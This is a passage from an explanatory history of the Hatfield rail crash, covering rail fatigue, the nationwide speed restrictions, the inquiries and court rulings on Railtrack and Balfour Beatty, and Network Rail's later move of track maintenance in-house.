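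One of those decisions was how stiff to make the suspension. When a train goes round a curve, each axle tends to swivel to point towards the centre of the curve. Primary yaw stiffness measures how strongly the suspension resists this. Designers made bogies (the frames that carry the wheels) stiffer as they optimised them for higher speeds. But if the suspension is too stiff, the axles stay almost parallel on a curve and the wheels push and pull along the surface of the rail, which makes fatigue more likely.

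The Hatfield train had Mark 4 coaches, whose yaw stiffness was more than twice that of the Mark 3, British Rail's standard 125 mph coach from the mid-1970s. The Mark 4 was also heavier, and its locomotive, the Class 91, pulled much harder than the Class 43 power cars at the ends of the earlier diesel trains.

| Kemp's measure | Earlier train | Hatfield train |
|---|---|---|
| Coach yaw stiffness (MNm/rad) | 17 (Mark 3) | 41 (Mark 4) |
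| Coach axle load (kN) | 100 (Mark 3) | 115 (Mark 4) |
| Locomotive tractive effort (kN) | 80 (each Class 43) | 190 (Class 91) |
| Locomotive power per axle (kW) | 330 (Class 43) | 1,200 (Class 91) |

There were good reasons for all of this. Passengers wanted air conditioning, and higher safety standards made coaches heavier. One powerful locomotive was cheaper than a locomotive at each end. It also complied with a safety ruling on carrying electricity between vehicles, though Kemp says nobody could find a definitive document containing it. More generally, smaller wheels allowed lower floors and easier wheelchair access, but they concentrated the load on a smaller patch of rail.

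The people in charge of the track added to the problem by swapping the left and right rails once the inside edges had worn down, to save on new rail. Train wheels are slightly conical, which helps them steer, but running against the sharp edge of a swapped rail made them behave as though the cone were much steeper. A bogie can then start to shake violently from side to side, so the Class 91's designers had to add a lot of damping to the suspension. They designed the train to cope with a conicity of up to 0.4, while the French optimised a high-speed train of about the same period for 0.05.

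Railways grease wheel flanges before curves to reduce wear. Too little grease increases friction, and too much can get onto the top of the rail and make trains take longer to stop. After privatisation, it was unclear whether the train operator or the track owner was responsible for greasing the flanges. Kemp writes that a large proportion of the lubricators turned out not to be working. GNER alleged that Railtrack had stopped lubricating flanges and cut back on grinding, which removes damaged metal from the surface of a rail, but these allegations were also unproven.

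In Kemp's account, no organisation was responsible for considering all these things together. Railtrack controlled the rails, but leasing companies owned the trains, train operators ran them and manufacturers designed them to somebody else's specification. The chairman of British Rail had been accountable for the safety of the whole railway. After privatisation, the lines of responsibility for many aspects of the wheel-rail interface met only in the Department for Transport. The strict commercial arrangements had also ended the practice of bringing the engineers together to find what Kemp calls the "least bad compromise".

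Kemp has declared an interest in this argument. He was engineering director of GEC Transportation Projects when it designed the Class 91, and at the time of the crash he was UK technical and safety director at Alstom, which had taken over the builder of the coaches. A train engineer has reason to blame the way the government organised the industry, but Kemp also knows how these decisions were made, and his figures are unfavourable to the locomotive he helped to produce.

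Kemp took the stiffness and axle loads from various sources, chose particular vehicles to compare, and says that other types did not all follow the same trend. The figures make it plausible that newer trains were harder on the rails, but they do not establish how much of the damage at Welham Green came from stiffness and how much from weight, traction or poor lubrication.

Kemp places some of the blame on British Rail. It never listed rolling contact fatigue in its specifications for the locomotives or coaches it bought, even though its own researchers had studied the problem. He writes that its management of the wheel-rail interface had never been particularly good and got worse as the industry prepared for privatisation. The new structure inherited the problem and made it harder for anyone to deal with. According to Ingenia, the industry set up the Wheel Rail Interface Systems Authority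 after Hatfield to bring the companies together and study the cracking. Kemp, who represented the train builders on it, says it was short-lived.

### The 1,800 speed restrictions

If ordinary trains were causing the cracking, the network probably had other bad rails. Railtrack imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions on 19 October 2000, two days after the derailment. It could not limit its search to old rail or to one kind of steel, because engineers had found gauge corner cracking in rails of various types and ages. Railway Gazette reported that some of these rails had been in service for less than a year.

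Corbett says that any rail with a crack longer than 30 mm had to have a 20 mph speed limit. Nobody knew how many restrictions this would produce. Railtrack's best estimate was 300, but three weeks later there were 1,800.

Trains ran late all over the country after Hatfield. The share arriving on time fell from about 88% to an average of 77%, according to the National Audit Office's 2004 report. Sir Alastair Morton, chairman of the Strategic Rail Authority, a new public body meant to lead the industry, called it "a collective nervous breakdown", according to Railway 200. The disruption may also have led to deaths, since Railway Gazette expected it to drive passengers back to the roads, where more than twice as many people died on an average day as had died at Hatfield. The Rail Regulator considered that services had returned to some form of normality by 21 May 2001, but RSSB says that replacing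 the rails took more than two years. Compensation and costs of £733 million turned what would have been a £199 million profit for Railtrack into a £534 million loss.

Many of the 1,800 restrictions may have been unnecessary. The government, the Regulator and the HSE thought Railtrack might have been too cautious, imposing restrictions too widely and for too long. They attributed this partly to Railtrack's lack of knowledge about its assets and partly to fear of prosecution. Corbett remembers a professor telling him that the engineers had stopped making engineering judgements because everyone was petrified.

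The total therefore doesn't show how many rails were about to break. An engineer with good records and recent test results might have let trains keep running over some of the cracks, but without that information it was hard to justify treating them differently from the one at Welham Green. The original estimate of 300 restrictions is better evidence of what Railtrack knew. Although Railtrack had chosen the 30 mm threshold itself, its estimate was too low by a factor of six because its contractors held the track data.

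## What the investigations and the courts concluded

In November 2000, while trains were still running slowly over suspect rails nationwide, Corbett told a committee of MPs that a contractor might have been to blame for the derailment. He said that four months earlier a Balfour Beatty employee had not followed the procedures for an ultrasonic testing device, according to The Independent's *Corbett blames contractor's error for Hatfield crash*. Balfour Beatty denied it.

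Corbett may have been right about the test, but that could explain only part of what went wrong. By then Railtrack knew the rail was cracked and had a new one lying next to it.

Official bodies took until July 2006 to finish working out who was responsible. Their conclusions differ, partly because they had different things to decide.

| Inquiry or court | Date of its conclusions | What it had to decide |
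|---|---|---|
| Lord Cullen's inquiry, part 2 | September 2001 | How the whole railway managed and regulated safety |
| The industry's own inquiry | October 2001 | What happened at Hatfield, and what condition the track, train and other equipment were in |
| Health and Safety Commission | June 2002 | How the main line used contractors for maintenance |
| Hatfield Investigation Board | August 2002 and July 2006 | What caused the Hatfield derailment, and how the HSE had regulated the companies |
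| Old Bailey, the criminal court in London | July to October 2005 | Whether two companies and five managers had committed crimes |
| Court of Appeal | July 2006 | Whether Balfour Beatty's fine was too large |

Cullen's inquiry arose from the Ladbroke Grove collision, and he did not investigate why a rail broke at Welham Green. It is easy to mistake for an inquiry into Hatfield because his second report discussed contractors at length and was published less than a year after the derailment.

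### The Hatfield Investigation Board

The HSE and the British Transport Police investigated the derailment together, with the police in the lead. The Investigation Board, chaired by Sandra Caldwell, a senior HSE official, oversaw the work. According to the Health and Safety Commission, the Board's independent members were a consulting engineer, a safety regulator from the Civil Aviation Authority and a former director of engineering research at British Gas.

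The Board had to establish the causes of the derailment, including the root causes, and pass on anything urgent. It also had to examine how the HSE had regulated the companies. An HSE official was therefore leading a review of the HSE, which is a reason for some caution about how the Board distributed the blame. But the outside members would have made it harder to go easy on the HSE, and the Board addressed several of its recommendations to the HSE.

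The Board could not publish a full report while prosecutions were possible. It issued its recommendations in August 2002 but did not give the full explanation for them until its final report in July 2006.

According to Kemp's summary, the final report of the HSE's investigation identified two underlying causes. Balfour Beatty Rail Maintenance had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work effectively. The trade magazine Building reported that the final report "strongly attacked" Balfour Beatty. It quoted the finding against the contractor but left out the one against Railtrack.

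This wording covers Railtrack's poor supervision but not its own failure to get the new rail fitted. The Board did address that failure in its recommendations, telling Railtrack to allow enough time on the track for maintenance, to finish urgent rail replacement on schedule, and to recognise and manage the risk whenever it missed the schedule. In its final report, the Board also urged the industry to pay more attention to the risk of deciding not to act. Each postponement at Welham Green fits that description fairly well.

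The Board gave most weight to the management of safety, maintenance and inspection, which it listed under "Direct causes". It listed research on metal fatigue, the design of track and trains, and economic regulation under "Contributory factors", which it thought had mattered only because the management failed. Kemp, who thinks the inquiry neglected why ordinary trains were cracking the rails, would presumably rank the causes differently. The Board's ranking makes sense for a single derailment, since a speed restriction would very probably have protected the train whatever had cracked the rail. It is less helpful for explaining why engineers then found cracked rails all over the network.

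### What the Board wanted to change

The Board named an organisation to take the lead on each recommendation. On managing contractors, that was Railtrack.

The Board recommended that Railtrack review its maintenance contracts for perverse incentives, but it did not think contracts were the only source of pressure. It asked the HSE, the Rail Regulator and the Strategic Rail Authority to keep looking for conflicts between train service targets and the safety culture that Cullen wanted. It also wanted senior and middle managers trained to handle conflicting priorities. This was sensible, because removing a contractor's reason to avoid speed restrictions would achieve little if the Railtrack managers accountable for delays still had the same reason.

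The Board also recommended that Railtrack start installing systems that would let it "retain and transfer" maintenance records if the contractor changed. Balfour Beatty's contract for the line through Hatfield ran until March 2001, and the last proposed date for replacing the rail was at the start of that year. If the rail had survived and the job had slipped a few more months, a different firm might have taken over inspecting the curve. Without the old records, its inspectors would not have known that the last ultrasonic test had failed to get a reading.

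The Board also wanted a database of the condition of rails throughout the network, with a priority and a latest date for repairing each seriously deteriorated site. The latest date is probably the most useful item, because a job never becomes overdue if its planned date can always be moved, as it was repeatedly at Welham Green.

Direct observation was the Board's answer to Railtrack's reliance on paperwork. Evidence from the later criminal case showed that a Balfour Beatty section manager had forged an inspection report not long before the derailment, as the barrister Tony Bingham recounts in Building. An auditor who checked the file would have found an inspection on record. To discover the truth, the auditor would have had to compare the report with the rail or go along on the next inspection.

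The Board also told the HSE to assess, within Railtrack's safety case, how the industry made sure that everyone responsible for track maintenance was competent, and then to check during inspections whether those arrangements worked. This covered the contractors' staff, whose competence records the 2000 Regulations had left out.

The Board wanted Railtrack to specify who was responsible for speed restrictions, and contractors to be ready to act. If two companies have the power to slow trains, each may wait for the other, so somebody needs to have the duty to do it. The Board also recommended a quicker way for employees to bring safety-critical matters to senior managers. A worried inspector could have used it if nobody with the duty acted.

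The Board thought its lessons applied to any large organisation that depends on monitoring the contractors who do its safety-critical maintenance. It did not tell Railtrack to stop using contractors.

### Whether contracting out was the problem

The industry held a separate inquiry, for which Railway Safety, a newly formed industry body, appointed an independent panel under John Mitchell. According to Railway Safety (2012), the panel's remit covered the circumstances of the accident and the condition of the track, train, signalling and electrification. The evidence that Railtrack had known about cracks two years before the derailment comes from this panel. Balfour Beatty later cited the inquiry for its "multiplicity of contributory factors", so each company could use it against the other, or at least to share the blame.

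The Investigation Board gave Mitchell all of its technical findings, so the industry panel did not work independently of the Board. Where the two agree about how the rail failed, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had examined the metal separately.

On 10 June 2002 the Health and Safety Commission published a report, *The use of contractors in the maintenance of the mainline railway infrastructure*. Lord Berkeley quoted it in the House of Lords a week later (Hansard, 2002). As he quoted it, the Commission held that contracting "was not a problem" and worked elsewhere, and that the real challenge was "better management and control", whether contractors or Railtrack did the work.

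Lord McIntosh, answering for the government, called the Commission's report "shattering". The Commission had cleared the use of contractors, but not Railtrack. If other industries can use contractors safely, Railtrack could not blame contracting for its own results.

The House of Commons committee that questioned Railtrack called the company's management of its contractors a "woeful" failure and wanted it to start employing track workers directly at once, according to Building. The Commission agreed that Railtrack had managed its contractors badly, but concluded that it should keep them.

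Welham Green partly supports both views. Moving Balfour Beatty's inspectors onto Railtrack's payroll would not by itself have got the new rail fitted, which favours the Commission's view that management matters more than who employs the workers. But getting it fitted would have depended less on good management if the inspectors and the people who fitted new rail had worked for the same organisation.

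The Commission also had some stake in the answer. The divided railway's safety case system came from its own advice, so it would have been awkward for the Commission to conclude that the division itself was the mistake. The Commission could still be right, and the comparison with other industries is fair.

### The duty that stays with the employer

The law had already settled who was responsible for safety when a company used contractors. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its business, or "undertaking", does not expose people other than its employees to risks to their health or safety. Failing to do so is a crime.

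The offence is exposing people to risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. Even if the rail at Welham Green had never broken, the two companies could still have committed an offence each time they let a full express pass over it.

Section 3 protected passengers on a GNER train because they did not work for Railtrack. The harder issue was whether maintaining the track counted as part of Railtrack's undertaking when another company did the work. A High Court ruling from February 1994 would have favoured Railtrack. In *RMC Roadstone Products Ltd v Jester*, a case about a firm that had hired contractors to repair a building, the judge held that if a company leaves a contractor to do the work as it thinks fit, the work is "wholly the contractor's undertaking". The mere ability to control the work was not enough to make the company responsible.

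On that view, a company could reduce its legal duty by paying less attention to its contractors. Railtrack's early contracts specified results and left the contractor to decide how to achieve them, so much of the track work might have fallen outside Railtrack's undertaking.

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected this approach on 14 November 1996. The Independent's *Law Report* (1996) sets out the facts. Associated Octel ran a large chemical plant at Ellesmere Port in north-west England. During the plant's annual shutdown in June 1990, a contractor, Resin Glass Products, was repairing the lining of a tank. One of its employees, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining with acetone, a highly flammable solvent, which he kept in an old paint bucket. His light bulb broke and ignited the vapour, and the fire burned him badly.

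Under Octel's system for controlling such work, the contractor's employees had to describe each job on a form before starting, and Octel's engineers had to consider the precautions and authorise the work. But the prosecution produced evidence that people followed this procedure perfunctorily. Octel gave Cuthbert protective clothing and a face mask, but no special lamp, no closed container for the acetone and no forced ventilation for the tank.

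Octel argued that it had no right to control how its independent contractor worked, so the accident did not result from how Octel ran its own business. Lord Hoffmann replied that this confused the liability a company may have for somebody else's wrong with the duty that section 3 imposes on the employer itself. Octel's business was running a chemical plant, which includes having its tanks repaired. If Octel hired someone to do that, it had to insist on whatever reasonably practicable conditions were needed to avoid the risk.

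The same reasoning is easy to apply to Railtrack, whose business of running a railway network included having the rails inspected and replaced. Octel's forms also resemble Railtrack's contractor assurance cases, because a procedure that was sound on paper gave little protection if people treated it as a formality. In the words of XpertHR's *Employers liable under HSW Act for risks caused by contractors*, the result is that an employer "cannot delegate" the duty.

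The ruling has limits. Whether an activity is part of an employer's undertaking is a question of fact, which a jury should normally decide. Section 3 also does not make a company guilty of every mistake a contractor makes, because the company can argue that it took all reasonably practicable precautions. Under an earlier case that the judges cited in *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd*, the relevant factors are the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of preventing it. Railtrack would have had difficulty using that defence for Welham Green, because its engineers had foreseen the risk and put the curve near the top of their list. Slowing the trains would have cost money, but it was a routine precaution.

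McIntosh told the House of Lords in June 2002 that Railtrack had continued "right up until recent times" to challenge the judges' ruling, under which it was ultimately responsible for contractors, subcontractors and even casual workers. He did not name the case, but his description fits Associated Octel. Railtrack was not a party to that case and could not appeal, so he presumably meant that the company disputed how the ruling applied to its own contractors.

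If McIntosh was right, Railtrack was contesting its legal responsibility for work that its own safety case committed it to control. He also said Railtrack had regarded safety and track maintenance as the contractors' responsibility, and that it had no engineer on its board. Corbett remembers engineers on the board in his time, so the last claim is doubtful, at least for the years before Hatfield.

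### The trial and the fines

Prosecutors charged both companies with manslaughter and with offences under the 1974 Act. The manslaughter charge against Railtrack ended in 2004, before the trial began. On 14 July 2005 the judge, Mr Justice Mackay, instructed the jury to find Balfour Beatty not guilty of manslaughter, and Railway Gazette reported that he would give no reason. Four days later, on the 93rd day of the trial, Balfour Beatty changed its plea to guilty on the single safety charge. On 6 September the jury convicted Network Rail, which had taken on Railtrack's liabilities, as Network Rail (2005) announced the same day. The judge also directed the jury to acquit the five managers of manslaughter, and the jury cleared them of the safety charges.

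Bingham's account of the appeal judgment gives the clearest picture of what Balfour Beatty had done wrong. The contract was worth £368 million over seven years, and several kinds of inspection were supposed to cover the same track:

- **Every week**, track workers looked at every yard of it for a specified list of defects. One inspector admitted that what he was doing was useless.
- **Every eight weeks**, a section manager was supposed to make a special inspection. He let the interval grow to five and a half months, and he was the one who forged a report.
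- **Every two years**, a track engineer had to check it. The engineer did so just two months before the crash, and the trains kept running at full speed.
- **Ultrasonic tests** produced results that pointed to danger, but the people who received them did not have the training to realise it.

The rail was supposed to receive many checks, but the same weaknesses in training and supervision seem to have affected several kinds of inspection. Clarke (2005), in *£13.5m fines for 'negligence' before Hatfield crash*, reported that defective monitoring had left the rail "virtually uninspected" in the months before the derailment. Staff still visited the site every week, but the visits evidently achieved very little. The judge held that senior management ought to have known.

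On 7 October 2005 Mackay fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million, and ordered each to pay £300,000 in costs. The largest previous fine for a safety offence in an English court was £2 million, imposed on Thames Trains after Ladbroke Grove. Mackay called Balfour Beatty's failure one of the worst examples of industrial negligence in a high-risk industry that he had seen in 30 years of working on similar cases. He said both companies had fallen short, but Balfour Beatty's failure "lay at the top of the scale". More than 750,000 passengers had travelled over the dangerous stretch.

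Network Rail has no shareholders and puts any profit back into the railway, so, as Mackay pointed out, his fine took money it could otherwise have spent on safety.

### Why the Court of Appeal reduced the fine

Balfour Beatty appealed, arguing among other things that it deserved more credit for pleading guilty, according to Building. On 5 July 2006 Lord Phillips, the Lord Chief Justice, and two other judges cut its fine to £7.5 million because they thought the difference between the two companies' fines was too great. They did not think Balfour Beatty's failings were less serious than Mackay had said.

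The court asked whether right-thinking members of the public who knew the facts would consider that "something had gone wrong with the administration of justice", and decided that they would. This is an established test for such cases, and Forlin's *Death at work* quotes it from the judgment.

This is a little puzzling at first. According to The Independent's *Balfour Beatty fined £10m for Hatfield disaster*, Mackay had put Balfour Beatty's culpability at "two or three times" Network Rail's. His fines were in the ratio

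10 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 2.9,

and after the appeal the ratio was

7.5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 2.1.

Both figures fall within his range. If he had the range right, there was nothing obviously wrong with the original fines.

But the appeal judges thought the case against Railtrack had been too narrow. They called it "unfortunate" that the prosecution had not focused from the outset on Railtrack's own failures to grind the rails regularly and to make sure the defective rail was replaced before it broke. Mackay had therefore felt obliged to impose sentences that did not accurately reflect each company's share of the blame.

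The court's criticism covers much of what the Board left out of its summary of the causes, which had mentioned only Railtrack's supervision of Balfour Beatty.

Cutting Balfour Beatty's fine was still an odd remedy for a case that had understated Railtrack's blame. But Railtrack's fine was not under appeal, so the judges could narrow the gap between the two fines only by lowering Balfour Beatty's. This reduced the companies' combined fines from £13.5 million to £11 million. *Company's rail crash fine reduced to £7.5m* (Taylor, 2006) reported that Lord Phillips said the reduction would still do justice to the victims.

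The judges also wanted a fine to bring the message home to a company's shareholders as well as its managers. Even the original £10 million was less than 3% of the seven-year contract's value, although the profit on the contract would be a fairer comparison.

### Balfour Beatty blames the whole industry

After changing its plea, Balfour Beatty did not deny blame but argued that others shared it. Its barrister, Ron Thwaites QC, told the court that its breaches were significant when "aggregated" with other people's failures or with a systemic failure of the railway. The company made the same argument to its investors on the day of the fines. Balfour Beatty's *The Hatfield Rail Accident* (2005) accepts "inadequacies" in patrolling and inspection, apologises for them, and attributes the accident to "a systemic failure of the industry as a whole".

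Some points in this defence are much stronger than others. Balfour Beatty correctly pointed out that Railtrack and other contractors were responsible for grinding and replacing the rail, that Railtrack had accepted at the trial that it failed to get the rail replaced on time, and that the prosecution's case included none of this. Nine months later the Court of Appeal criticised the prosecution for the same omission.

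Balfour Beatty also said that people understood little about gauge corner cracking at the time, and that immediately after the accident the industry identified over 2,400 sites for testing and new rail. That is a reasonable excuse for failing to notice a cracked rail, but a poor one at Welham Green, where the company said it had recommended grinding and replacing the rail many months before the derailment. The recommendation is evidence against Railtrack, as Balfour Beatty intended, but it also means that the company knew the rail needed replacing and went on inspecting it without getting the trains slowed.

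Its claim that it had never worked outside the industry's standards on patrolling and inspection is the hardest to accept. It does not fit well with an eight-week inspection that slipped to five and a half months, and no standard can have allowed a forged report.

The Investigation Board's recommendations give some support to the idea of a wider failure. The Board asked train operators, leasing companies, the HSE and the economic regulators, as well as Railtrack and its contractors, to take the lead on one or more of them. But many of those recommendations concerned train design or factors that the Board considered secondary. Even if the whole industry was involved in the failure, most of the responsibility could still lie with Railtrack and Balfour Beatty, because only they were in charge of this rail.

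When he sentenced the companies, Mackay also called the separation of track ownership from maintenance one of the "indefensible features" of privatisation, and welcomed its end under Network Rail. The Health and Safety Commission had concluded in 2002 that contracting was not the problem. Mackay had spent nine months on a trial about one contract that had gone badly wrong, which gave him a good basis for judging Balfour Beatty but a weaker one for judging contractors in general.

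## Bringing maintenance back in-house

Network Rail moved the last maintenance workers onto its own payroll in July 2004. This ended the separation that Mackay called indefensible, more than a year before he sentenced the two companies in October 2005. Network Rail had not planned this when it took over from Railtrack. For most of its first year, it tried to keep the majority of the contractors and control them better.

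### From Railtrack to Network Rail

Hatfield pushed up Railtrack's costs when the bill for modernising the West Coast Main Line was already out of control. The government brought forward £1.5 billion of funding that Railtrack was not due to get until after 2006, but according to the National Audit Office the company's finances kept getting worse. On 7 October 2001 the High Court put Railtrack into administration at the request of the Transport Secretary, Stephen Byers. The court was satisfied that the company was, or was likely to be, unable to pay its debts. Administrators then ran the business for a year.

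The government wanted a new owner for Railtrack that would put any surplus back into the railway. It engaged a team to create one, and the Strategic Rail Authority spent £26.5 million supporting the team's bid, which was the only one. The new company, Network Rail, took over in October 2002, paying £500 million for Railtrack's shares and taking on £6.3 billion of debt. Instead of shareholders, it had 114 members representing groups with an interest in the railway, including the train operators.

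Network Rail had no shareholders, but other commercial pressures remained. Bonuses for directors and senior managers depended on meeting targets. The Rail Regulator wanted Network Rail to cut the delays it caused from 14.7 million minutes in 2002-03 to 9.1 million in 2008-09, and to spend less. Managers therefore still had reasons not to slow trains over a doubtful rail.

### Loose nuts at Potters Bar

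The administrators were still running Railtrack when another train derailed on the East Coast Main Line, at Potters Bar, a few miles south of Welham Green. Just before one o'clock on 10 May 2002, a train from King's Cross to King's Lynn crossed a set of points at 97 mph. The points, which are movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, moved while the train was passing over them. The last coach broke away, slid into the station and came to rest on the platform under the canopy. Six passengers died, and masonry falling from a bridge killed a woman in the road below. Another 76 people were injured.

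Steel rods called stretcher bars hold the two movable rails the right distance apart. At Potters Bar the nuts that secured the bars had come loose or gone missing. The maintenance contractor was Jarvis, which had evidently taken over this part of the line after Balfour Beatty's contract ended in March 2001. Its staff had apparently fully inspected the points on 1 May and looked at them again on 9 May, without reporting a problem. That evening a station announcer travelling over the same place reported a rough ride. A supervisor went out to check, but looked at the wrong line after an apparent misunderstanding in the signal box.

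The HSE reported in May 2003 that poor maintenance of the points was the main cause. It found similar but less serious faults in other points nearby, and thought that people had probably not fully understood how the points were designed or what kept them safe.

At Potters Bar, unlike at Hatfield, the people who looked at the track seem not to have realised that anything was wrong with the points. Before the Hatfield derailment, everyone responsible for the rail at Welham Green knew it was bad, but nobody slowed the trains. Clearer lines of authority might have got that rail replaced, but inspectors would still need to be taught to recognise a dangerous set of points.

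Jarvis at first suggested sabotage, but nobody ever found solid evidence of it. The company admitted liability to the victims' families in April 2004, almost two years after the derailment. Network Rail, which had inherited Railtrack's liabilities, was fined £3 million in May 2011.

### Taking back the decisions

After Hatfield, a review of maintenance produced a plan called the New Maintenance Programme. Railtrack's engineers, and later Network Rail's, would decide what work the track needed and when, and then check that the contractors had done it properly. The contractors would still inspect the track, do routine work and repair defects. Hansard records that ministers presented the plan to Parliament in July 2003 as a fundamental change, although the contractors still needed their assurance cases.

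Coucher told Railway Gazette that Network Rail had first planned to use the new programme in 15 contract areas and to employ the workforce directly in three others. He called the programme "the final attempt to make contracting of maintenance work". It started in East Anglia in June 2003 and, he said, was very successful there.

Network Rail was supposed to learn from the three direct areas what maintenance really cost and how to do it more efficiently. The areas would also have allowed a fair comparison between contractors and Network Rail's own staff, working under the same owner in the same years. But on 24 October 2003, four months after the first area changed hands, Network Rail announced that it would take over maintenance in every area.

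| Date of transfer | Area | Previous contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2003 | Reading | Amey |
| November 2003 | Wessex | Balfour Beatty |
| January 2004 | East Midlands | Serco |
| 1 April 2004 | East Coast Main Line; Central; Liverpool, North Wales and Merseyrail | Jarvis |
| May to July 2004 | All remaining areas | The remaining contractors |

Jarvis had given up its three contracts two weeks before the announcement. According to Building, Jarvis said the new contracts Network Rail had prepared would have meant more risk and lower margins. Coucher says Network Rail had already decided to take the work back by then, but stock exchange rules stopped it from telling Jarvis. Whichever company moved first, Jarvis's complaint suggests a practical limit on reforming the contracts, because a customer can keep all the important decisions for itself only if a firm is willing to sign on those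 terms.

The transfer of the Jarvis areas was the largest up to that point. Network Rail (2004) put it at 3,250 workers, covering 24% of the network. The company completed the transfers in July, when the last 4,600 workers moved over. *Delays tumble as maintenance and operations are unified after almost 10 years* (Network Rail, 2004) gives the total as some 16,000 people, almost 600 depots and more than 5,000 road vehicles. The company had originally expected 18,500 people. Some of the difference may be agency workers, since Coucher said that Network Rail would need fewer of them.

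The contractors could have kept their best people by giving them other work before the transfer, but nearly everyone moved, including all but one of the workers at Reading and all but 14 of those at Jarvis. This helped continuity, but it also meant that the track in August 2004 was mostly inspected by the same people as before, with the same training. Network Rail had more control over their future training, which it lengthened. It also planned five new training centres and started an apprenticeship scheme for about 1,000 young people over five years, though these changes would take years to make much difference.

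Some of the contractors' managers thought the change came just as their work was paying off. Peter Maddocks, who moved from Serco to Network Rail, described the "major disappointment" of his old team, which had spent three years getting to that point.

### Why Network Rail did it

In its announcement of 24 October, Network Rail (2003) gave three reasons for the decision: consistently high standards of maintenance across the network, savings from an annual budget of £1.2 billion, and better trackside safety. It complained of duplicated management and complicated procedures for reporting, inspecting and handing back the track. It did not mention Hatfield or Potters Bar, and its discussion of safety was mainly about the people working on the line.

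Alistair Darling, by then the Transport Secretary, began with cost when he explained the decision to MPs four days later. He said that the cost of the same unit of work varied by up to 60% between similar parts of the country (Hansard, 2003). Network Rail expected the change to contribute to savings of up to £300 million a year within three years.

Darling blamed the contracts set up at privatisation, under which, he said, firms decided what work to do and then billed Railtrack for their costs plus a fee. He conflated two kinds of contract. The original contracts were for a fixed sum that fell over time, and Railtrack began paying costs plus a fee only when it replaced them.

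An MP asked why private firms were still maintaining the London Underground, and Darling replied that their contracts were different because they paid for outcomes. But the first Railtrack contracts had also specified outcomes, and Coucher told Railway Gazette that he was not sure such contracts suited a railway. The government and Network Rail both supported bringing maintenance in-house, but their views of what had been wrong differed slightly.

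The Conservative transport spokesman, Tim Collins, said his party had not opposed taking a few areas in-house, because it accepted that Network Rail needed to compare its own staff with contractors. He asked why the company was now abolishing that comparison, and pointed out that the contractors it blamed for high costs were the same firms that had worked for Railtrack. Darling answered that Network Rail had learned what it needed from the three areas, but at that date only Reading, with just over 400 workers, had moved in-house.

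Coucher insisted that the decision was not a "knee-jerk reaction" and that there was "nothing wrong" with contracting out maintenance as such. He said the customer had to specify the work more closely, take more of the decisions, and never hand over a broken system hoping somebody else would fix it. Network Rail went further, he explained, because it wanted to standardise and automate the work everywhere, which he thought it could never do through 20 contracts.

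*The need for a strategic approach on the railways*, by Thanh, Madelin and colleagues, gives more weight to safety as a motive. It calls the decision a long-overdue recognition that nobody can abdicate responsibility for safety on the railway, although it adds that other factors were involved. The infrastructure controller had never been legally able to hand over that responsibility, but employing the workforce let it meet the responsibility much more directly.

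### How much the change achieved

Coucher reported that in the 24 weeks to the end of March 2004, delays in the Reading area fell by 38% compared with the previous year, against 19% to 21% in the rest of Network Rail. He did not attribute all of the difference to in-house maintenance.

The National Audit Office found that delays caused by Network Rail fell by 26% across the country in the last three months of 2003, when contractors were still maintaining at least 18 of the 20 areas. Something other than bringing maintenance in-house must have produced most of that fall. By July 2004 Network Rail claimed an average reduction of 21% in the areas that had been in-house for some time, about the same as the rest of the organisation had achieved over the winter.

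Delays were also a strange measure of the reform, since a rail can crack for months without holding up a train. Network Rail's *Over £100 million maintenance birthday present to the railway* (2005) adds that the condition of the infrastructure had "markedly improved" in the first year, but gives no figure.

The claims about money are easier to check:

- **May 2004.** John Armitt, the chief executive, told a committee of MPs that the initial savings were £70 million a year, according to Public Finance's *We're value for money, says rail chief*.
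- **July 2004.** Network Rail expected to save around £700 million over five years, or £140 million a year on average.
- **July 2005.** It had saved more than £100 million in the first year, which it described as 8% towards the regulator's target of 31% by 2009.

The last figure is at least consistent with the size of the budget. Railway Gazette put the maintenance bill for 2003-04 at £1.32 billion, and 8% of that is about £106 million. But all these numbers came from Network Rail, and none came close to the £300 million a year that Darling had mentioned, though that total was supposed to take three years to reach and to include other savings. In May 2004 the National Audit Office considered the financial benefits of Network Rail's initiatives still unknown.

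The target itself puts the savings in proportion. Maintenance in 2003-04 cost 50% more in real terms than in 1995-96. Network Rail aimed to reduce the bill from £1.32 billion to £0.9 billion by 2008-09. If those figures are in constant prices, and spending in 1995-96 counts as 100, the result would be

150 × 0.9 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 102.

Complete success would therefore have returned maintenance costs to roughly their level when the contractors took over. That would still have been an achievement, because traffic had grown considerably since then, but it would have fallen far short of the 30% reduction that Railtrack had expected from contracting out.

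### What stayed with the contractors

Network Rail kept using contractors to renew worn-out track, and awarded new five-year contracts for this work in April 2004. It also kept using them for enhancements, such as new signalling. The government argued that these were separate projects for specialist workforces, with several firms competing to do them, much like building a motorway. British Rail had also contracted out major work of this kind.

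The contractors also kept most of the heavy machinery that runs on the track, at first under a one-year arrangement. Network Rail planned to keep hiring these machines because it did not want separate ones for maintenance and renewals.

The division between inspecting an old rail and fitting a new one, which had mattered so much at Welham Green, therefore survived, but from 2004 the inspector, the engineer who ordered the new rail and the people who decided when to close the line all worked for Network Rail. If the new rail was fitted late, the company could not say that another organisation was responsible for the old one in the meantime.

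Staff in the East Midlands told Coucher that the work had become much easier because they now sat in the same place and planned together. He was not a neutral witness, but the benefit is believable, since people who no longer have to settle which company pays for a repair can spend that time deciding how to do it.

Renewals still needed checking. In the same statement to MPs, Darling said Network Rail was concerned that Jarvis had not fully carried out its work on new track around Cheadle Hulme, on the West Coast Main Line. Network Rail was having the work redone and had begun an investigation. Bringing maintenance in-house would not prevent such problems, but Network Rail was more likely to notice them with more engineers of its own.

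### The missed inspection at Grayrigg

On 23 February 2007, an express from London to Glasgow derailed at 95 mph near Grayrigg in Cumbria. All nine vehicles came off the track and eight fell down an embankment. One passenger, Margaret Masson, died, and 88 people were injured, 30 of them seriously. As at Potters Bar, the stretcher bars in a set of points had failed, but at Grayrigg Network Rail's own staff maintained the points.

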